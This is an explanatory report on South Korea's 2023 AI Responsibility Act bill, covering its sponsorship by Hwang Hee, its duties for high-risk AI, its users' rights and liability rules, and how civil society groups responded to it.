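# South Korea's 2023 AI Responsibility Act bill and the question of Jang Hye-young's role

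## What was the AI Responsibility Act bill, and who introduced it?

The AI Responsibility Act bill (인공지능책임법안) was a proposal for a general law on artificial intelligence in South Korea. Hwang Hee, a Democratic Party lawmaker and former culture minister, introduced it in the National Assembly, South Korea's parliament, on 28 February 2023 with thirteen co-sponsors. It combined state support for the AI industry with duties for businesses whose AI could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights, and it provided for a committee to mediate disputes. The bill never became law. The Assembly passed a general AI law, the AI Basic Act, in December 2024, but that law came from a later round of bills.

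Hwang was the bill's lead sponsor, the lawmaker whose name comes first on it. Some accounts wrongly give that role to Jang Hye-young of the Justice Party, working with civil society groups. It is unclear whether Jang was one of the thirteen other lawmakers who signed the bill.

The bill has two names in English because the Korean word 책임 (*chaegim*) can mean either responsibility (a duty) or liability (having to pay for harm). Digital Policy Alert, a database that tracks digital regulation worldwide, uses "Artificial Intelligence Liability Act". *The Lawmaker is Studying Hard with ChatGPT*, from the Seoul newspaper The Asia Business Daily, uses "Artificial Intelligence Responsibility Act". Both translations are accurate, since the bill dealt with both responsibility and liability.

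The bill's number, 2120353, is a more reliable way to identify it than either name. The first two digits stand for the 21st National Assembly, which sat from 2020 to May 2024, and the rest is a serial number. Korean lists often drop the first two digits, so the bill also appears as no. 20353. The serial number suggests that the Assembly had received more than 20,000 bills in less than three years.

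### How a bill becomes law, or lapses

A South Korean lawmaker needs ten signatures, including their own, to introduce a bill. The Assembly then sends the bill to the standing committee for its subject, in this case the committee for science, ICT and broadcasting. Much of the detailed work happens in that committee's bill-review subcommittee, which goes through the text and often combines overlapping bills. The full committee then votes on the bill, the Legislation and Judiciary Committee reviews it, and the whole Assembly votes on it.

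The AI Basic Act went through the last of these steps quickly. The judiciary committee approved it on 17 December 2024, as The Asia Business Daily reported in *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee*, and the full Assembly passed it nine days later. The text then had to go to the government, according to *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024), a note on the vote by the law firm Shin & Kim. The president then had fifteen days to veto it before it became law.

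Most bills never get that far. Under Article 51 of the constitution, a pending bill carries over from one session to the next but lapses when the lawmakers' term ends. Anyone who still wants the bill has to reintroduce it in the newly elected Assembly and collect the signatures again.

Some lawmakers introduce bills in an Assembly's final days even though they know the bills are unlikely to pass. Kim Woong of the People Power Party introduced an "Electronic Human Rights Bill" on 27 May 2024, two days before the 21st Assembly ended. It included rules on whether the user or the creator is responsible for damage caused by AI. He explained in The Asia Business Daily's *Feel Free to Copy* that he had left the bill in the Assembly's database for somebody else to pick up later. A bill's presence in the database is therefore weak evidence that anyone expected it to pass.

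### The Assembly after ChatGPT

Hwang introduced the bill three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its statement of reasons relies heavily on the chatbot as justification. In the translation in Digital Policy Alert's *Korea* (2023), the sponsors wrote that ChatGPT had passed a million users in five days and could write academic papers, reports and program code. They also pointed out that the EU, the United States and China were all competing to invest in AI and to build a legal basis for it.

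The sponsors then argued that because AI automates decisions "according to pre-designed algorithms", it necessarily shuts people out of making them. They listed the resulting harms as breaches of privacy, discrimination, security problems and a loss of trust in the systems. This description of AI doesn't quite fit ChatGPT, because nobody designs a language model's answers in advance. It fits credit-scoring and recruitment systems much better, and those are among the uses the bill listed as high-risk.

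ChatGPT came up often in Korean politics that spring. According to The Asia Business Daily, President Yoon Suk-yeol mentioned having used it to draft his New Year's address, and one lawmaker used it to write a press release attacking the other party's farm bill. The Speaker, Kim Jin-pyo, was preparing his own AI legislation. The Asia Business Daily counted twelve pending AI-related bills and listed the Responsibility Act first among its examples. It also quoted the education committee chair, Yoo Ki-hong, as saying the chance of AI promotion bills passing in that Assembly was "almost zero".

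Most of the proposals from these months were narrow. Nearly all the bills in the law firm Shin & Kim's June list, *인공지능 관련 주요 법안 발의현황 및 정책 동향* (2023), amended an existing law to deal with one use of AI. For instance, employers would have to tell job applicants that they were using AI in hiring, or publishers would have to label content made with it. The only general AI bills on the list were Hwang's and an industry bill from December 2022.

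### The merged framework bill

By the time Hwang introduced his bill, the Assembly already had a leading candidate for an AI law. Two weeks earlier, on 14 February 2023, lawmakers had approved a single text that combined seven older bills, titled the Act on Fostering the AI Industry and Establishing a Foundation for Trustworthy AI.

That date comes from Digital Policy Alert's *Introduced Act Fostering the AI Industry*, which says the text passed the science committee. It had in fact passed only the bill-review subcommittee, as Park (2023) states explicitly in *인공지능의 공정성･책임성･투명성･윤리의식(FATE)를 위한 입법논의 동향과 시사점*, a briefing for the National Assembly Research Service. As the parliament's own research office, the Service is the better authority. After the subcommittee vote, the text still had to pass the full committee, the judiciary committee and the whole Assembly.

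Park also names the lead sponsors of the seven bills: Jung Pil-mo, Lee Sang-min, Yang Hyang-ja, Lee Yong-bin, Min Hyung-bae, Yoon Young-chan and Yoon Du-hyeon. Neither Hwang nor Jang is among them. Hwang's bill came too late for the merger and stayed a separate proposal. It was still waiting for the subcommittee in August 2023, according to *AI 규제법 도입에 따른 국제사회의 동향*, a trend report from SPC, a Korean software copyright association.

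Byoung-il Oh, president of the digital rights group Jinbonet, wrote in an article for APC, an international network of such groups, that the Ministry of Science and ICT had been consulted on the merged text. The ministry had been promoting the AI industry as a national strategy since 2019.

Accounts differ on how much regulation the merged bill contained. Digital Policy Alert describes a national AI plan, an AI committee, ethical principles and requirements for high-risk AI. Oh saw a bill for the industry, with no duties or penalties to make providers control risks and no remedy for people harmed by AI. Outsiders had little to check either account against. As late as August, SPC noted that the text was not public, though it was able to quote a key article. The bill probably contained requirements but no means of enforcing them, which would be consistent with both descriptions. Oh's complaint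 about missing penalties and remedies is specific, and Digital Policy Alert's short summary mentions neither.

### "Allow first, regulate later"

The dispute over the merged bill was mostly about the principle of "allow first, regulate later" (우선허용·사후규제). Under this principle, anyone may develop and release an AI product without asking permission, and the state intervenes only if problems appear. Drug makers, by contrast, must show that a drug is safe before selling it. The principle puts the burden on the government to justify restricting a product that people may already be using.

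The industry bill of 7 December 2022 included this "allow first" principle in its text. Shin & Kim summarised the bill as a promotion law that would let companies research AI and launch services first, with regulation only where something went wrong. Companies would not have needed approval before launch, but in high-risk fields they would have had to notify people in advance and take steps to make their systems trustworthy.

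The merged bill kept the principle in Article 11. The wording SPC quoted requires national and local government to allow, as a rule, AI research and the release of AI products and services. They may restrict a technology or product if it endangers people's lives, safety or rights, or if it markedly harms public safety, order or welfare. This wording favours developers because restriction is optional even when the danger is real, and harm to the public at large must be marked to justify it.

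Critics thought the clause contradicted the promise in the bill's first article to protect people's rights and dignity. SPC relayed the objection that a dangerous system could lawfully reach the public before anyone had examined it. This objection seems right but incomplete. The usual reply is that nobody can list the dangers of a new technology in advance, and that an approval regime would delay many harmless products to catch a few bad ones. That reply is much stronger for a translation app than for a system that decides who gets emergency care.

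The idea predates December 2022, and Oh traces it to the government's National Strategy for AI of December 2019. The science ministry also applied it outside AI, in a plan for regulating the metaverse (shared virtual worlds) that it announced on 2 March 2023, two days after Hwang introduced his bill. For the ministry, this was close to a standard approach to new technology.

Hwang's bill also had a permissive clause, so it is hard to present as the simple opposite of the merged bill. In Digital Policy Alert's translation, Article 17 lets anyone develop or use AI, but says the government "shall restrict" AI that harms, or is likely to harm, people's life, body or property. If the translation is faithful, Hwang's bill differs from the merged one by requiring the government to act, and to do so even when harm is only likely.

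The merged bill never passed. The Asia Business Daily's *Kwon Chil-seung, Democratic Party Lawmaker Who Proposed the 'AI Basic Act'*, published during the next Assembly, attributed its failure to a lack of consensus amid controversy over principles such as this one.

### The sponsors, and Jang Hye-young

The evidence that Hwang was the lead sponsor is about as strong as it could be without the bill's own title page. Shin & Kim's *Policy and Law Report Vol.176* (2023), a bulletin for the law firm's clients, came out on 8 March 2023, eight days after the bill. It lists the AI Responsibility Act bill under "황희의원 등 14인" ("Hwang Hee and others, 14 lawmakers"). The total in this Korean formula includes the lead sponsor, so thirteen others signed.

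The March bulletin refers to this bill, not another with the same name. It gives the same date and the same statement of reasons, including the figure of a million ChatGPT users in five days. It also links to the same page of the Assembly's database as the firm's June list, which does give the bill's number. Hwang led another bill of the same name in 2024, and Shin & Kim include him among the sponsors of the nineteen bills that the Assembly merged into the AI Basic Act.

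Jang Hye-young represented the Justice Party, a small left-wing party, in the 21st National Assembly. She introduced six bills in the last ten days of the term, according to The Asia Business Daily. One would have banned unrecorded subcommittee meetings on tax law, and another would have moved oversight of public institutions from the finance ministry to the prime minister. She told the newspaper she had persuaded several lawmakers to join her so that people would know somebody had tried.

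Nothing there concerns AI, and no available record connects Jang with bill no. 2120353. A Korean-language web search found no AI bill with her as lead sponsor. She is not among the sponsors of the seven bills merged in 2023 or the nineteen merged in 2024. She had left parliament before the 2024 merger because her party won no seats in that April's election. The search did not cover her complete list of bills or newspaper archives, so it cannot rule out a minor AI bill that attracted no notice.

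Jang may also have been one of the bill's thirteen co-sponsors. The law firm's bulletin gives only their number, but the list of signatories in the Assembly's database would settle the question. It would not be surprising if she had signed. The Justice Party had six seats, too few to introduce a bill alone, so she needed signatures from other parties and had good reason to sign their bills in return. But a co-sponsor agrees only to support a bill, so Jang's signature would not make her its author.

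The dates are a problem for the civil society part of the story. Oh's article, which does not mention Jang, describes how digital rights groups worked on their own AI bill during 2023. They took their draft to a wider forum of activists and experts on 22 November, almost nine months after Hwang had introduced his bill. When Oh wrote the article, they still intended to propose the draft to the Assembly.

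## What would the bill have required, and who would have paid for harm?

In Digital Policy Alert's translation, the AI Responsibility Act bill has 34 articles, and most of its requirements for businesses concern high-risk AI. Developers of high-risk systems would have had to assess, document and supervise them. Businesses that deployed those systems would have had to tell users about the AI and watch for violations of users' rights. Users could have claimed compensation for damage caused by a business breaking these rules, unless the business proved that it had not been negligent.

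### Which systems count as high-risk

The bill defines AI very broadly, as anything that electronically implements human intellectual abilities such as learning, perception and judgment. High-risk AI is a much smaller class. Under Article 2, a system belongs to it only if it has a significant effect on people's life, physical safety or basic rights, falls into one of seven fields, and appears in a presidential decree (detailed rules that the government issues under a law, without a vote in the Assembly). The fields are:

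- human life, which the bill doesn't explain further
- biometric recognition
- major infrastructure, such as transport, water, gas, heating and electricity
- recruitment, staff evaluation and job placement
- essential public and private services, such as emergency services and credit assessment for loans
- state powers that may infringe basic rights, such as investigation and prosecution
- immigration and asylum, including document checks and risk assessment

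The decree would have mattered more than the list of seven fields, because no system would have been high-risk without one, and the government could have kept the high-risk class as small as it liked within those fields. The law was to take effect a year after promulgation, which would have left some time to write the decree.

Education is missing from the list, so software that grades exams would probably not have counted as high-risk. General chatbots are missing too, even though the sponsors had cited ChatGPT to justify the bill. A chatbot could have counted as high-risk only when used for particular purposes, such as screening job applicants.

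### Duties of developers and deploying businesses

Some duties apply to every AI business, whatever the risk. Article 5 requires them to "endeavor" to follow the bill's basic principles, which include not discriminating by gender, age, ethnicity, religion, social status, economic situation or political views. They must also "actively provide relief" to users who suffer damage, but the bill doesn't define relief.

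Companies above a certain size would have had to run a "Business Operator Responsibility Committee". A decree would have set the threshold by sector, sales and number of users. The bill would have allowed the committee to survey the ethics of the company's algorithms each year and publish a report, and the science ministry to help fund it. Because the survey was optional and the bill had no rules on who sat on the committee, a company could have complied with a committee of its own managers that never published anything.

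Article 19 has the main duties for developers of high-risk AI. They must:

- assess whether the system poses a significant risk to life or physical safety
- keep digital documents for each stage of development
- keep records that make the results traceable
- give information to users
- keep the system under human management and supervision
- strengthen cybersecurity during development

They must also explain the algorithm's operating principles to users and stakeholders, except where a decree treats the information as a trade secret.

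The risk assessment covers only life and physical safety, although recruitment and credit scoring are presumably on the high-risk list because of their effect on basic rights. A developer of recruitment software could have completed the assessment honestly without checking whether the software gave women lower scores for being women.

Article 20 covers the deploying business, which uses AI to provide a product or service. A bank that buys a scoring system is one example. The translation calls this business an "artificial intelligence user", which is easy to confuse with the bank's customer. The business must continuously monitor the system for violations of users' rights and tell users in advance that the service runs on high-risk AI. If the system could seriously endanger users' life or physical safety, the business must explain the danger in terms they can understand.

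Developers would have handled this largely in-house, without having to register a system, send the risk assessment to a regulator or wait for approval before launch.

### What users could ask for

Article 21 is the strongest part of the bill for individuals. Users of a high-risk product or service may ask for an explanation of it, object to it or refuse it, and the business must tell them about these rights. Users may also request data to check whether the AI has put them at a disadvantage. The business must comply unless another law or "justifiable grounds" excuse it.

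If the business refuses, the user can turn to the Information and Communications Strategy Committee, an existing government body. The committee may order disclosure, and the business then has seven days to hand over the data.

The other rights, to object and to refuse the AI, give users limited protection. The bill doesn't say what has to happen after an objection, so a business could record it and leave its decision unchanged. The bill also doesn't entitle a user who refuses the AI to a human decision instead, so refusing may mean going without the service.

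Explanations also raise a technical problem. The legal scholar Kim Yun-myung notes in *Regulatory Governance for AI Safety* (2024) that deep neural networks combine so many probabilistic judgments that people couldn't follow the formula even if someone explained it. A decree would have had to require something simpler, such as the main factors behind a result. The right to data may have been more useful in practice, since a customer can spot a wrong income figure without understanding the model.

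### Who would have paid

Under Article 22, a business that developed or deployed high-risk AI would have had to compensate users for damage resulting from a breach of its duties under the Act. The bill has no rule for dividing the compensation between a developer and a deployer if both are at fault.

The user would have had to show that the business broke one of its duties and that the breach caused the damage. Article 22 doesn't expressly put this burden on the user, but the person suing normally bears it. In Korean product liability cases, for example, that person must in principle prove the defect and the damage, according to *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025).

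The business could then have escaped liability, or reduced it, by proving any one of five things:

1. The AI did not cause the user's damage.
2. The business did not supply the product or service.
3. The business acted without intent or negligence.
4. Nobody could have discovered the defect with the science and technology available at the time of supply.
5. The defect arose because the business followed legal standards in force at the time of supply.

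The third defence makes Article 22 a fault liability rule, so a careful business would pay nothing, or at least pay less. Under strict liability, a business pays for the harm even if it took every reasonable precaution.

The bill does shift part of the burden of proof, though. In an ordinary negligence claim under South Korea's Civil Act, the injured person has to prove that the other side was negligent, whereas Article 22 requires the business to prove that it wasn't. This helps a user who can show, for example, that a company kept no development records but doesn't know why. The advantage is limited, because proof that a company breached a legal duty is usually strong evidence of negligence anyway.

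The fourth and fifth defences add little to the third, since a business that couldn't have discovered a defect was hardly negligent in missing it. Both also refer to a "defect", although a claim under Article 22 depends on a breach of the Act, not a defect. They seem to be borrowed from product liability law.

Taxpayers could have borne part of the cost, because the bill would have let the government subsidise premiums for high-risk AI businesses that insured themselves against damage claims. The government could have recommended this insurance but not required it, so a user who won a claim against a small, uninsured developer might still have gone unpaid.

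### How this compares with the Product Liability Act

Under the Product Liability Act, a manufacturer must pay for harm that a defective product causes to people or to other property. *Product Liability* (Park, Song and colleagues, 2025), a guide to the Korean rules, describes this as strict liability. Lack of negligence is a defence to a Civil Act claim but not to a claim under the Product Liability Act.

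Hwang's bill repeats three of the Act's four defences almost word for word: the manufacturer did not supply the product, nobody could have discovered the defect at the time, or the defect came from following the law. The bill omits the fourth, which protects makers of parts and raw materials who followed the product manufacturer's design or instructions, and adds the defences of no causation and no fault.

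Hwang's bill also lacks a limit that the Product Liability Act places on defences. Under Article 4(2) of the Act's original text, in force from 2002, a manufacturer that knew or could have known of a defect after supplying the product, and failed to act, loses every defence except that it did not supply the product. The omission is serious for AI because many faults appear only in use and the provider can often fix them remotely. A business that ignored a known fault would have struggled to prove that it wasn't negligent, but it would have needed only one of the five defences, and it could still have argued that the fault was undiscoverable at the time of supply.

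The Product Liability Act also eases the claimant's burden of proof. Since 2018, courts have presumed a defect and its link to the damage if the claimant shows that the accident happened in normal use, that its cause was under the manufacturer's exclusive control, and that such accidents don't usually happen without a defect. Hwang's bill has no such presumption, so users would have relied on the right to data for evidence of a breach.

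Even with the presumption, claimants struggle. Courts often accept the manufacturer's argument that the claimant wasn't using the product normally, according to Kim and colleagues. On 1 December 2026, an Assembly subcommittee approved an amendment to ease the burden of proof for people who suspect that their vehicle accelerated by itself, the newspaper Edaily reported in *급발진 피해자 입증책임 낮아진다*.

The Product Liability Act probably doesn't cover most AI, so the bill may not be as weak by comparison as it looks. The Act covers movable goods, and Park and colleagues report that the majority view among lawyers is that software isn't one. They add that no precedent settles the point and that the Act may cover a device with software stored in it. A robot with faulty software might therefore count as a defective product, but an online credit-scoring service most likely wouldn't.

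For pure software, then, the fairer comparison is with the Civil Act, and the bill would have given claimants more help than that law does. Park Shin-uk, in *The Implications of Recent Artificial Intelligence Laws for Private Law* (2025), points out that Korean civil law has no counterpart to Article 823(2) of the German Civil Code, which gives people a claim for damages when somebody breaks a law meant to protect them. Park concludes that damages claims over AI output are therefore very unlikely to arise in South Korea. The bill's most useful legal idea was probably Article 22, which would have filled this gap for high-risk AI by stating explicitly that a breach of the Act leads to compensation.

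Kim Yun-myung would go further than the bill did. Kim argues for no-fault liability and a reversed burden of proof as effective ways to make AI safe, and suggests removing the product liability exemptions where AI can affect basic rights. Defenders of the exemptions usually argue that companies shouldn't have to pay for dangers nobody could have known about, and may abandon useful products if they have to. That worry is reasonable for a small developer but less convincing for a large bank, which can insure itself and spread the cost over millions of customers far more easily than one customer can bear a loss.

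### An example: a refused loan

Suppose a bank uses AI to score a customer's credit and then refuses her a loan. Suppose also that a decree has designated the scoring system as high-risk, and that a rejected applicant counts as a "user", which the bill's definition does not settle.

Before scoring her, the bank has to tell her that the service uses high-risk AI and that she may ask for an explanation, object or refuse. It doesn't have to warn her about the risks, because that duty covers only life and physical safety. If she refuses the AI, the bank may decline to consider her application.

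After the refusal, she asks for an explanation and for the data behind her score. If the bank withholds the data, saying that disclosure would expose its scoring method, she can ask the Strategy Committee to order disclosure. The committee has no deadline and may decide against her. If it orders disclosure, the bank has seven days to comply.

She may use the data only for the purpose for which she requested it. If that purpose was to check whether the AI had disadvantaged her, the bank might object to her using the data in court. A careful applicant would mention a possible legal claim in her request.

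Part of this dispute might fall outside the bill, because Article 6 leaves personal information, which includes credit records, to other laws such as the Personal Information Protection Act. Yang Seung-yeop notes in *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계* (2025) that this Act now gives people a right to consent and a right to know in relation to AI. The bill's rights would therefore overlap with the Act's.

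Suppose the data show the system confused her with someone who had defaulted on a debt. She can apply to the Artificial Intelligence Dispute Mediation Committee, a new body of up to 20 members under the science ministry. Its members may include judges, lawyers, professors, industry executives and people recommended by civic or consumer groups. The committee has 60 days to draft a settlement, but it can extend that deadline. The draft may propose compensation and steps to prevent the same error.

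Each side then has 15 days to accept. If both accept, the agreement has the same force as a settlement in court. Silence counts as rejection, so the bank can end the process by doing nothing. Only public institutions have to take part in mediation, unless special circumstances excuse them. If she takes the steps one after another, the periods of seven, 60 and 15 days add up to 82 days, not counting the time the Strategy Committee needs to decide on her request for data.

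If mediation fails, she can sue for damages, but her case is difficult. A wrong score isn't in itself a breach of the Act. Failing to tell her about the AI would be a breach, but she would have been refused the loan even if the bank had told her. Her best argument is probably that the bank failed to monitor the system, and that proper monitoring would have caught such mix-ups before they affected her.

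She could also claim discrimination, since the bill's principles mention economic situation. But lenders have to consider an applicant's economic situation, and businesses only have to try to follow the principles.

Even if she proves a failure to monitor, the bank can respond that it tested the system regularly and had no reason to suspect a problem. If the court believes that, she may get nothing. Otherwise, she still has to put a figure on her loss, such as the extra interest she paid to another lender. Few people would go to court over that amount, so for most customers the realistic benefits are the data and the chance to have the error corrected.

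### Was it a rights-based alternative to "allow first, regulate later"?

The "rights-based" part of the label fairly describes Articles 21 and 22 of Hwang's bill, which gave users specific rights and a route to compensation. "Alternative" is harder to defend, because the bill also let companies launch AI without permission and devoted much of its text to helping them.

Shin & Kim's June 2023 list could make the contrast between Hwang's bill and the December 2022 industry bill look greater than it was. Its one-line summary of Hwang's bill mentions only the duties of AI businesses and of those using high-risk AI, so anyone comparing the two summaries would think the bills were opposites.

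The full text also promotes the AI industry. Its purpose clause mentions safe and reliable AI, the growth of the industry, economic development and quality of life, but not rights. The chapter on promotion has 11 of the 34 articles, more than twice as many as the chapter on high-risk AI, and provides for state-funded research, loans for facilities, pilot projects, training and support for smaller companies. The science ministry would have run most of these programmes while also drafting the national plan for high-risk AI and hosting the mediation committee, so its job of growing the industry could have conflicted with protecting people from it.

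The bill favors developers most clearly in Article 14, which lets them copy and transmit copyrighted works for large-scale data analysis, as long as they have lawful access to the works and aren't using them to enjoy the ideas or feelings expressed. They may keep the copies for as long as the analysis requires. Authors get no payment and no way to opt out. The article is also hard to reconcile with Article 6, which leaves copyright to the Copyright Act, so a court might have had to decide which rule prevailed. A separate bill on Shin & Kim's list, from 8 June 2023, took the more conventional approach of amending the Copyright Act itself.

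Article 17 is the biggest problem for the label. The government's duty to restrict dangerous AI goes further than in the merged framework bill, but the bill still permits AI by default. It doesn't specify which authority decides that harm is likely or what restrictions that authority may impose.

The duties on high-risk AI depart from a pure "allow first" approach, because developers would have had to assess risks and keep records while building a system. Kim Yun-myung argues for clear rules before launch, since regulation that arrives only after something goes wrong is unpredictable and can wipe out a large investment. Even companies might accept that argument. Hwang's bill only partly met this concern. It left the high-risk designations, the trade-secret exception and the procedures for explanations to later decrees, so a company reading the bill in 2023 couldn't have known whether most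 of it applied to its products.

The bill also contains no fines for companies and no penalty for disobeying an order to disclose data within seven days. Its one reference to criminal law treats outside members of the mediation committee as public officials for certain offences. A company that skipped its risk assessment would have faced no penalty unless a user suffered damage, found out about the breach and sued.

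## What did civil society groups want, and did they back the bill?

Civil society groups wanted a binding AI law with an independent supervisor, penalties for companies that broke it, and rights for everyone an AI system affects. They wrote their own draft, but no lawmaker introduced it as a bill. No available record shows that any group helped write the 2023 AI Responsibility Act bill or endorsed it. Four groups praised parts of the version Hwang Hee introduced in 2024 but objected to other parts.

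### The 2021 declaration and the groups' own draft

The groups' demands are older than ChatGPT. On 24 May 2021, 120 organisations published a declaration calling for an AI law with four elements, which Oh lists in his article for APC:

- a national system for supervising AI
- transparency and participation
- assessment and control of AI's risks
- a way for people to get redress

Oh points to Korean cases to explain the concern. The chatbot Lee Luda, launched in December 2020, produced hate speech about women, disabled people and other groups. Institutions used AI to screen job applicants without checking how well it worked. The justice and science ministries gave a private company facial recognition data from airport immigration without people's consent.

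Campaigners got the airport project stopped. But contractors had already trained their systems on about 170 million immigration records, as Yeo-kyung Chang, who runs the Institute for Digital Rights, explained in the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *South Korea Faces Discussion and Concerns Regarding an 'AI-Based Society'* (2026). Stopping the project didn't undo the training, which is a good argument against "allow first, regulate later".

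When the Assembly's subcommittee approved the merged framework bill in February 2023, the groups asked the full committee not to take it up. *Research on AI Policy and Issues in key Areas in South Korea* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the groups' side of these events, because Jinbonet and the Institute for Digital Rights produced it. Chang and colleagues write that the subcommittee's minutes show little debate on the main issues. The groups had addressed their objections to the committee, but the science ministry replied instead, on 26 April. Chang and colleagues believe the ministry was effectively in charge of the bill's content.

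At least one industry body seems to have been well informed. BSA (2023), a trade association for software companies, wrote to the committee and the ministry on 13 February, the day before the vote, and already understood that Yoon Du-hyeon's bill would be the basis of the merged text.

The groups spent 2023 working on their alternative, and APC funded the 22 November forum where they discussed the draft. Oh thought the old Assembly was unlikely to discuss AI properly before the April 2024 election, so the groups planned to approach the new one. In July 2024 he said that an alliance of 14 groups would soon submit its draft (Yoo, 2024, *South Korean civic groups to draft own AI bill to secure more*).

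The draft never became a bill. On 3 December 2024, the day President Yoon declared martial law, the groups filed it as a legislative petition through Kim Nam-geun, a Democratic Party lawmaker. A petition is a request for the Assembly to consider a proposal, and it needs only one lawmaker to present it, rather than the ten needed to introduce a bill. The science committee had already approved the merged AI Basic Act. Chang and colleagues say the groups hoped to use their text as a basis for improving the law later. Kim is the only lawmaker known to have presented the draft in any form. Jang Hye-young had left parliament months before the petition was filed.

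### Did any group help with the 2023 bill?

Civil society groups probably didn't back Hwang's 2023 bill. Chang and colleagues describe the campaign in detail, including the merged bill, the exchange of letters with the ministry and the petition, but they don't mention Hwang's bill. That would be a strange omission if the groups had helped write it.

Oh's later comments also suggest that Hwang was not bringing the groups' proposals to parliament. In an article for APC after the AI Basic Act passed, Oh wrote that no lawmakers had fought to protect people's safety and human rights from AI.

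The bill's justification doesn't sound much like the 2021 declaration either. In Digital Policy Alert's translation, the sponsors begin by calling AI "a top policy task for national survival".

An activist could still have spoken privately with Hwang's office. The bill's risk assessments, notices to users and mediation committee also met some of the 2021 demands, at least partly. But the European Union's 2021 proposal for an AI law could explain the resemblance, since its list of high-risk uses was much like Hwang's. Korean civil society was also studying the European debate, according to Oh.

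### What four groups praised in 2024

On 31 October 2024, four civil society groups sent the Assembly *인공지능 법안에 대한 시민사회 의견서* ("Civil society opinion on the AI bills"), which is the clearest evidence of what civil society thought of Hwang's approach. The groups were Jinbonet, the Institute for Digital Rights, the watchdog People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, and the digital information committee of Minbyun, an association of progressive lawyers. They compared 11 pending bills, including Hwang's new AI Responsibility Act bill, no. 2203235.

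The opinion is about the 2024 bill, so it can't count as support for the 2023 one. But the clauses it describes closely match those in the 2023 bill, including some article numbers, and most of the comments would apply to both.

The groups liked that Hwang's bill separated the duties of developers from those of businesses that deploy AI. Eight of the other bills had a single list of duties for businesses "related to" high-risk AI, which left it unclear whether a duty fell on the company that built a system or the one that used it. Those bills also typically required explanations only as far as technically possible. The groups asked who would be responsible if a business used an unexplainable system for an important decision.

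They also preferred Hwang's term "high-risk AI" to "high-risk-area AI", which most of the other bills used, because not every system used in a hospital or power plant is dangerous. They approved of several items on his list that most other bills lacked, such as immigration, prosecution and biometric recognition outside criminal investigations.

Hwang's list wasn't wider in every respect. In the groups' comparison table, his column has no separate entry for medical devices, nuclear facilities or decisions by public bodies that affect citizens, all of which appear in most of the other bills. Some of these might have fallen under his broader headings, such as "human life". The groups also wanted to add uses his bill left out, including emotion recognition, student assessment, court decisions and elections.

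They most strongly praised Article 21, on users' rights. They wrote that one of the biggest problems with the bills was indifference to the people AI affects, and only Hwang's bill gave users of high-risk AI any specific rights. His was also one of only three bills with principles on discrimination and transparency.

The groups praised individual clauses in several lawmakers' bills. They welcomed Kim Woo-young's definitions, Kwon Chil-seung's article on banned AI and Lee Hoon-gi's article on impact assessments. They qualified their approval of Hwang's separate duties with the Korean word *geunama*, which means roughly "at least". They were probably choosing parts for a merged law. They didn't ask the Assembly to pass Hwang's bill, and they concluded that most of the 11 bills leaned too far towards promoting the industry.

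### Who counts as a "user"?

The groups objected to Article 21 mainly because it protects "users", a word that may not cover everyone an AI system makes decisions about. They gave the example of a person whose entitlement to welfare is assessed by AI, whether or not that person agrees to it. An official operates the software, so the claimant may not count as a user.

Chang and colleagues report that a woman in Serbia lost her welfare status after donations for her daughter's funeral, worth about 170 euros, were counted as regular income. Suppose a Korean welfare office made the same mistake with software it had bought. If the claimant is a user of the welfare service, she can ask for an explanation and for the data. If only the office is a user, she has no rights under Article 21 and no claim under Article 22, because that article compensates users.

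The groups also raised the harder case of police using AI to profile suspects. A suspect may never learn about the software, and it would be odd to call him the user of a police investigation. Hwang's list classes investigation as high-risk because it can infringe basic rights, but the bill probably gave no rights to the people exposed to that risk.

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act fills part of the gap. It lets people refuse or demand an explanation of a fully automated decision that significantly affects their rights or obligations. But these protections don't apply when an official makes the final decision, and the Act exempts some automated decisions by public authorities. Many welfare systems are only partly automated. Since July 2024, for example, the welfare ministry has used AI for first phone consultations with households that may be in crisis, and officials then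 use the results in their own assessments.

Giving the same rights to "affected persons" would have fixed the drafting problem fairly easily. The groups also wanted those people to be able to complain to a public authority, so that they wouldn't have to take on a company or a government office alone.

### Penalties, bans and the science ministry

The four groups thought Hwang's bill shared three other weaknesses with most or all of the competing bills. The first was that businesses faced no penalty for ignoring their high-risk duties, so the groups doubted that companies would feel any pressure to comply. They admitted that many of the duties were too vague to punish anyone for breaking, and wanted lawmakers to make them more specific while adding penalties.

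Hwang's bill also did not ban any use of AI. The EU's law bans practices such as social scoring, with fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Only Kwon's bill had a comparable article, and it left the choice of what to ban entirely to a later decree. The groups argued that a product would be harder to ban once companies had invested in it, and that letting companies develop something the state might later ban was also bad for industry.

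They also objected to the science ministry's role. All 11 bills had the ministry in charge of the law, even those that created a committee under the president or prime minister. The groups wanted an independent authority because they thought the ministry was biased towards promoting AI and had shown neither expertise nor interest in protecting safety and human rights.

This last objection was probably the most important, because penalties are of little use if the body responsible for imposing them doesn't want to do so. An independent regulator might struggle to find enough technical staff, but it wouldn't also have the job of promoting the industry.

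### The case for lighter rules

The ministry and the industry argued that South Korea was still at an early stage of adopting AI. According to Oh's summary for APC, they believed the country should first make its AI companies internationally competitive, and that it wouldn't be too late to introduce rules gradually. Some opponents of regulation also said the EU was regulating AI because it had fallen behind.

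The ministry replied that penalties required social consensus, which the groups dismissed as a truism that applied equally to every other clause. Chang and colleagues report that the government's reply on bans was that only the EU had them and that they could hold back the industry.

Supporters of lighter rules made their case at a public committee hearing on 24 September 2024, which The Korea Times covered in *First public hearing on AI law held in National Assembly*. Bae Kyung-hoon, the head of LG's AI research institute, proposed a minimal set of standards that the Assembly could amend as society's understanding improved. Choi Kyung-jin, a law professor at Gachon University, wanted the general law to contain only principles for every sector, with separate rules for each field. He also asked for special exceptions to speed up innovation, according to Asia Economy's *Special Measures Needed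 Such as Personal Data Regulation Sandbox for Korean AI*. Yoo Seung-ik of People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy argued that the law wouldn't succeed without effective enforcement.

Choi's argument is reasonable, since a hospital and a bank need different rules, but it depends on the rules for each sector being adopted. The ministry made a similar promise that December, when critics questioned the AI Basic Act's scope and its treatment of copyright. The ministry replied that "follow-up legislation can be enacted", The Asia Business Daily reported.

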